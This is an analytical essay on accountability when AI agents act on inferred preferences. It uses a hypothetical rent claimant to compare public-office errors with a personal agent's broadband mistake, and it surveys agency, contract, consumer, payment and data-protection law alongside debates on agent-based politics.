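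Researchers could test this by repeating Project Deal every year with members of the public. Some participants would get the best paid model, some the best free one, and some would bargain for themselves. In the first experiment, having Opus as the seller's agent added $2.68 to an average price of about $20, or 13%. If that gap fell to 2% or 3% over several generations of models, Krier would be right about bargaining. If free agents kept improving but the gap stayed near 13%, cheaper agents alone wouldn't be enough to close it.

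The experiment should also give some agents ten times as much computing power as others using the same model, to test whether money can still buy an advantage when the software is equally good. Some participants should face agents working for real companies, which have more to gain from a hard bargain than colleagues selling small items such as ping-pong balls. Before trading starts, each participant would privately record the lowest price they would accept for what they are selling and the highest price they would pay for what they want. Researchers could then calculate how much each person gained without relying on participants to notice a bad deal.

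## Who answers for a wrong inference

Suppose Rosa gets $300 a month towards her rent from a public office. She misses an appointment because her bus doesn't come. The office's software treats a missed appointment as a sign that a claimant no longer needs help, and closes her claim. That week, her personal agent renews her broadband. Rosa has bought the fastest plan three times in a row, so the agent assumes she would agree to it again and signs a two-year contract at $70 a month. She bought those plans for a work-from-home job she has since left. A $30 plan would suit her now, so she will pay $960 too much over the two years.

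The office and the agent made the same error when they treated something Rosa did as evidence of what she wanted without finding out why she did it. But she has a much better chance of correcting the office's error than the agent's.

### A letter and a bill

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give people notice, reasons and a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments. If an office plans to cut off Rosa's payments because she missed an appointment, a letter giving that reason lets her see what the office inferred and reply that her bus didn't come. If she wins, the public pays what she is owed. If the office's rule on missed appointments keeps causing such mistakes, a court or legislature can make the office change it.

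An institution can take years to answer for a wrong inference. From 2015, under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government spread people's annual earnings evenly over the year and inferred from the result that many had claimed too much in benefits. In 2019 it conceded in court that one such debt had no lawful basis, and in 2020 it agreed to refund 470,000 debts. One case led to so many refunds because the government had calculated all these debts the same way.

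Rosa's agent sends no letter, and her $70 broadband bill looks like any other and doesn't mention her earlier purchases. If she notices the problem, she could complain to the broadband company, the agent's developer or her bank, but each might refer her to another while she pays the bill. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by four British regulators, warns that dealings between agents could make it harder for consumers to work out whom to contact. Only the developer can change how the agent interprets past purchases, and Rosa has little power to make the developer do so.

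### Whether the agent had authority

Agency law covers people who act for others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants them to act. The law therefore already depends on inferred preferences. A human assistant who had bought Rosa's last three plans with her approval could probably sign a fourth. If the assistant knew she had left her job, it would be less reasonable to believe she wanted another plan, and Rosa might be able to claim her losses from the assistant.

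Rosa can't claim anything from software, because the Restatement and American rules on automated contracting both treat computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if nobody reviews the terms. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as typing 11 instead of 1. That doesn't fit Rosa's case, because she typed nothing and the program that misjudged her was her own.

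The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to adopt, is slightly more generous. It attributes a program's action to the person using it, but the other side can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. This exception would help Rosa if her agent had ordered 70 broadband lines, but not with an order for one fast line, because the broadband company would not find that odd.

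Sellers need a rule like this, because few would deal with agents if customers could disown any purchase they regretted. But the rule leaves Rosa with the loss, even though she is less able than the developer to find out how the agent works.

Consumer law gives her a claim against the company that supplies the agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In one example, a comparison service uses an agent to ask customers for their preferences and find the cheapest matching deals. The results should match what the customer asked for, and the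 service should disclose how much of the market it searched.

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a case even closer to Rosa's, in which a shopping and finance agent switches a customer to a deal that doesn't reflect their preferences. It suggests compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions, audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. Rosa's agent followed her instruction to renew her broadband, so she would have to argue instead that a competent service would have asked before committing her to $1,680.

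In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy. Rosa has no written statement of what she wants from broadband, so she would find it harder to prove that her agent had inferred it wrongly.

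### Who pays for a disputed purchase

American law limits what customers lose when someone uses their card without permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, warns that this protection may not cover payments made by AI agents. If a customer gives a card to another person who then makes payments the customer didn't intend, the customer may be liable. Rosa would be no better off if her agent counted as a tool rather than a person, because she would then have made the payment herself.

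The table shows how the American card rules would probably apply to her.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses Rosa's card number | The bank, apart from a small capped amount if she reports it promptly |
| The broadband company never connects the line | The broadband company, if she paid by credit card and disputes the charge |
| Her agent chooses a plan she doesn't want | Rosa |
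| Her agent pays with her debit card after she has told the bank it no longer has permission | The bank |
| A scammer hijacks her agent | Unclear |

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were keen on agents but didn't know what protection they had or where to turn after a mistake. They also warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions.

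Banks have a commercial interest here, since they could lose income if agents stop using cards. But customers do seem confused about their protection. *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026 by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, surveyed 5,026 adults and found that only about two in five correctly identified how much protection they have when they use tools like ChatGPT for financial advice. Publicly available language models from large technology companies are currently outside the FCA's remit. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the FCA will review the limits of that remit within three to six months.

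PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest American banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. This restriction prevents some expensive mistakes, but it also stops an agent from paying a bill on time for a customer who would have forgotten it.

Payment companies are working on better proof of permission. EMVCo (2026), which sets technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework for showing that a consumer delegated authority to an agent. The FIDO Alliance (2026), a standards group for secure logins, is developing specifications from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it is still largely undecided who bears the loss in a dispute.

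A signed record of permission would help Rosa if her agent exceeded a spending limit, but it could hurt her in the broadband case. If she had authorised up to $80 a month for broadband, the record would prove that the agent was allowed to sign the contract, though it would not show whether she wanted it.

### Seeing and correcting the profile

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and have inaccuracies corrected. Personal data can include opinions and inferences. California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences.

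Rosa would still have to show that an entry was wrong. The entry "Bought the fastest plan three times" is true, and "Prefers fast broadband" was true while she worked from home. Her most useful right may be to complete the record, because adding that she has left the job would improve the agent's next decision more than deleting the purchases would.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by machines if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The restriction would probably cover the closure of Rosa's rent claim, but the effects of a broadband contract may not be significant enough.

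If she switches to another agent, she has the right to take her purchase history with her. Under European regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover what the first company inferred. The new agent might therefore start with the same three purchases and reach the same wrong conclusion. If she runs an agent on her own laptop, the GDPR mostly won't apply to her use of it, because the regulation exempts purely personal activities. She can edit the profile herself but has no company to complain to.

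People also can't correct an inference they don't know about. Stanford HAI warns that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life can infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status that the person never disclosed. Rosa's agent might infer from the missed appointment and a few late bills that she is becoming forgetful. She should be able to see that inference in her file, but a file of such guesses would harm her if her insurer or employer obtained it.

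### Would agents make power more accountable?

Krier argues that it is harder to steal something with a public price, though he concedes that a government can break its own promises because nobody stands above it to enforce them. He imagines a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party. Today, the billionaire might quietly bribe an official. In Krier's system, the billionaire's agent would have to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access. Bribery would still be possible, but people could compare it with an open market. Krier also wants AI systems to audit public spending, look for signs of corruption, and watch for regulators who serve the industries they oversee.

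The argument is strongest for monitoring officials. An automated audit of Rosa's office could count how many people reapply soon after losing their support over a missed appointment. If many do, the rule is probably wrong, and the audit might find this in weeks.

A public offer does less to expose mistakes by the agents who accept it. Suppose Rosa's agent takes $5 for the beach because she hasn't been there for two years, but she has been working weekends and misses it. An auditor could confirm that she received the $5, but the reason her agent accepted would be in her profile, and Krier wants users to have complete privacy over their profiles.

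Mistakes by agents may also be harder to add up. If a public office wrongly closes 20,000 claims, an auditor can find them in one database under the same code. If an agent with a million users puts 20,000 of them on the wrong broadband plan and each loses $960, they lose $19.2 million in total. But each user has a private contract with one of many companies, and few would hire a lawyer over $960. DRCF adds that a network of agents can cause harm even when each one appears harmless, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible.

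A developer that keeps all its users' records could look for the pattern, for example by checking how many downgrade as soon as their contracts end. It may not want to publish what it finds. Agents that run on users' own devices keep those records away from the developer and from anyone else who could discover a shared mistake. This design best protects Rosa from a disloyal company, but it also makes it harder for her to learn that thousands of others have the same problem.

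### When an agent represents a citizen

Krier would also give every citizen an agent that deliberates about policy on their behalf, delegates some subjects to trusted experts, and seeks compromises with millions of other agents. He argues that a human representative can't truly represent thousands of different people. He does not want agents to micromanage nuclear safety or monetary policy, and he accepts that the system would need new rules to stop minorities from holding majorities hostage.

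One of the tasks he gives these agents is "constructing preferences on emerging issues". Small errors in that work could change a result. Suppose 48% of a town's residents support a new road and 52% oppose it. If agents misread one in ten people on each side, they will report 48.4% support, and the road will still lose. But if they read every supporter correctly and mistake one in ten opponents for supporters, perhaps because those people drive a lot, they will report 53.2% support, and the road will win.

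A councillor who misjudges the town has a public voting record and can lose the next election. Rosa's agent answers only to Rosa, who may never learn how it voted on a road she hadn't heard of. Other residents can't check whether her vote reflected her own view or the agent's guess from her petrol receipts. Edelman and colleagues have a similar concern about agents that extrapolate from people's past preferences. An agent could instead explain the proposal, suggest a position and leave the vote to its user. Fewer people would take part, but those who did would cast their own votes.

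### People the agent does not serve

An agent that infers its user's preferences perfectly can still harm others, because it acts on its user's behalf. Suppose Rosa's office has 100 appointments a week for 80 people who need one each. Forty of them have agents that each book two appointments, in case one turns out to be inconvenient. That leaves 20 appointments for the other 40 people. Twenty people get no help while 40 appointments go unused, and the office's software may treat the unused appointments as evidence that demand is falling.

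None of these agents has misread its user or broken the law. Krier's usual remedy is to put a price on such harms, but charging for spare bookings would be a poor policy for an office that serves people who struggle with rent. A limit of one booking each would work better, and the office has to set it because no agent has a duty to.

Prices also depend on someone representing the people affected. When homeowners block new housing, some of the people who would have moved in don't know they have lost anything. Krier proposes that agents work out this loss and make the homeowners pay for it. The agents would have to infer what people would have paid for homes that were never built, with no observed choices to check the estimate against.

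### Do personal advisers make politics private?

A good agent might solve Rosa's problem by booking her a taxi next time. If it does this for everyone, fewer people will complain about the buses or the office's rule. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised a similar concern about Benjamin Lang's proposal for AI advisers that reason with people about their values and goals. Queloz argued that these advisers could turn political matters into "problems to be handled by self-improvement, therapy, or private prudence".

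Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, argues that whether a personalised AI adviser draws attention away from politics depends on the user. Someone who mainly wants inner peace may treat oppression as a psychological obstacle, while someone who cares about politics could use an adviser to understand it better. Lang thinks an adviser that pushed political concerns on a user would no longer be personalised.

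Lang is right that the effect isn't inevitable, since personal advice doesn't rule out politics. But one of his safeguards makes it more likely. To prevent manipulation, he wants the adviser to receive information only from its user. Rosa's adviser would then be told about her missed bus, but not about the 300 other claimants who had missed appointments for similar reasons, unless she found out and told it. Without that information, a taxi looks like the obvious answer.

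Queloz and Lang also disagree about how easily a user could contest an adviser's view of them. Queloz imagines an adviser telling a user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's objection is an outlier. Lang answers that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and compares it to hearing the same thing from 30 close friends and relatives. That reply is fair if the adviser has 132 sincere statements, but weaker if it has records of 132 nights of watching videos, because the user could have repeated the same unwanted choice every night. Friends might also know why someone acted as they did.

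Neither philosopher offers evidence about how people behave. An experiment could give two groups of claimants the same adviser but have it tell only one group how many others had the same problem. If many more people in that group complained about the rule, Queloz's concern would apply to advisers that lack such information, and supplying it would be an easy way to address the concern.

### What it costs to make inferences contestable

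The office could phone people before closing their claims. If a call costs $10 and one in five people who miss an appointment still need help, the office would spend $50 to prevent each wrongful closure. A wrongful closure would cost Rosa $300 a month.

An agent could ask before it acts, though the DRCF warns of "consent fatigue", in which users approve requests automatically. If the agent has a 2% chance of choosing a contract that costs its user $960 too much, the expected loss is $19.20, which justifies a one-minute question. For a grocery order with the same 2% chance of error and a possible loss of $5, the expected loss is 10 cents, and most people would rather not be asked.

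Users also need a way to undo mistakes. British and European consumers can cancel many online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, so Rosa wouldn't have to prove that her agent misread her. But she might not notice the mistake until the first bill arrives. Lawmakers could start the 14 days when the user first sees what the agent chose, though sellers would face more cancellations and might raise their prices.

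The law could make the agent's supplier pay for mistakes that users discover later, unless the supplier can show that something the user said or did justified the agent's choice. At the same error rate, this would cost the supplier up to $19.20 per contract, which it would probably pass on to users, but it would give the company that can fix the agent a reason to do so. Some users would falsely claim that the agent had misread them, so the supplier would need a log of the agent's reasons. To protect privacy, the log could stay on the user's device, and only the disputed entry would go to the supplier or a court.

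To find shared mistakes, someone would have to ask users what they had wanted. A regulator could interview 500 randomly chosen users of the agent's million each year. With a 2% error rate, it would expect to find ten people on the wrong plan, enough to suggest a problem affecting thousands. At $40 each, the interviews would cost $20,000, compared with losses of $19.2 million. The regulator would need a list of users from the developer. Developers may not have one for agents that run entirely on people's own devices, so for those the regulator would have to rely on volunteers.
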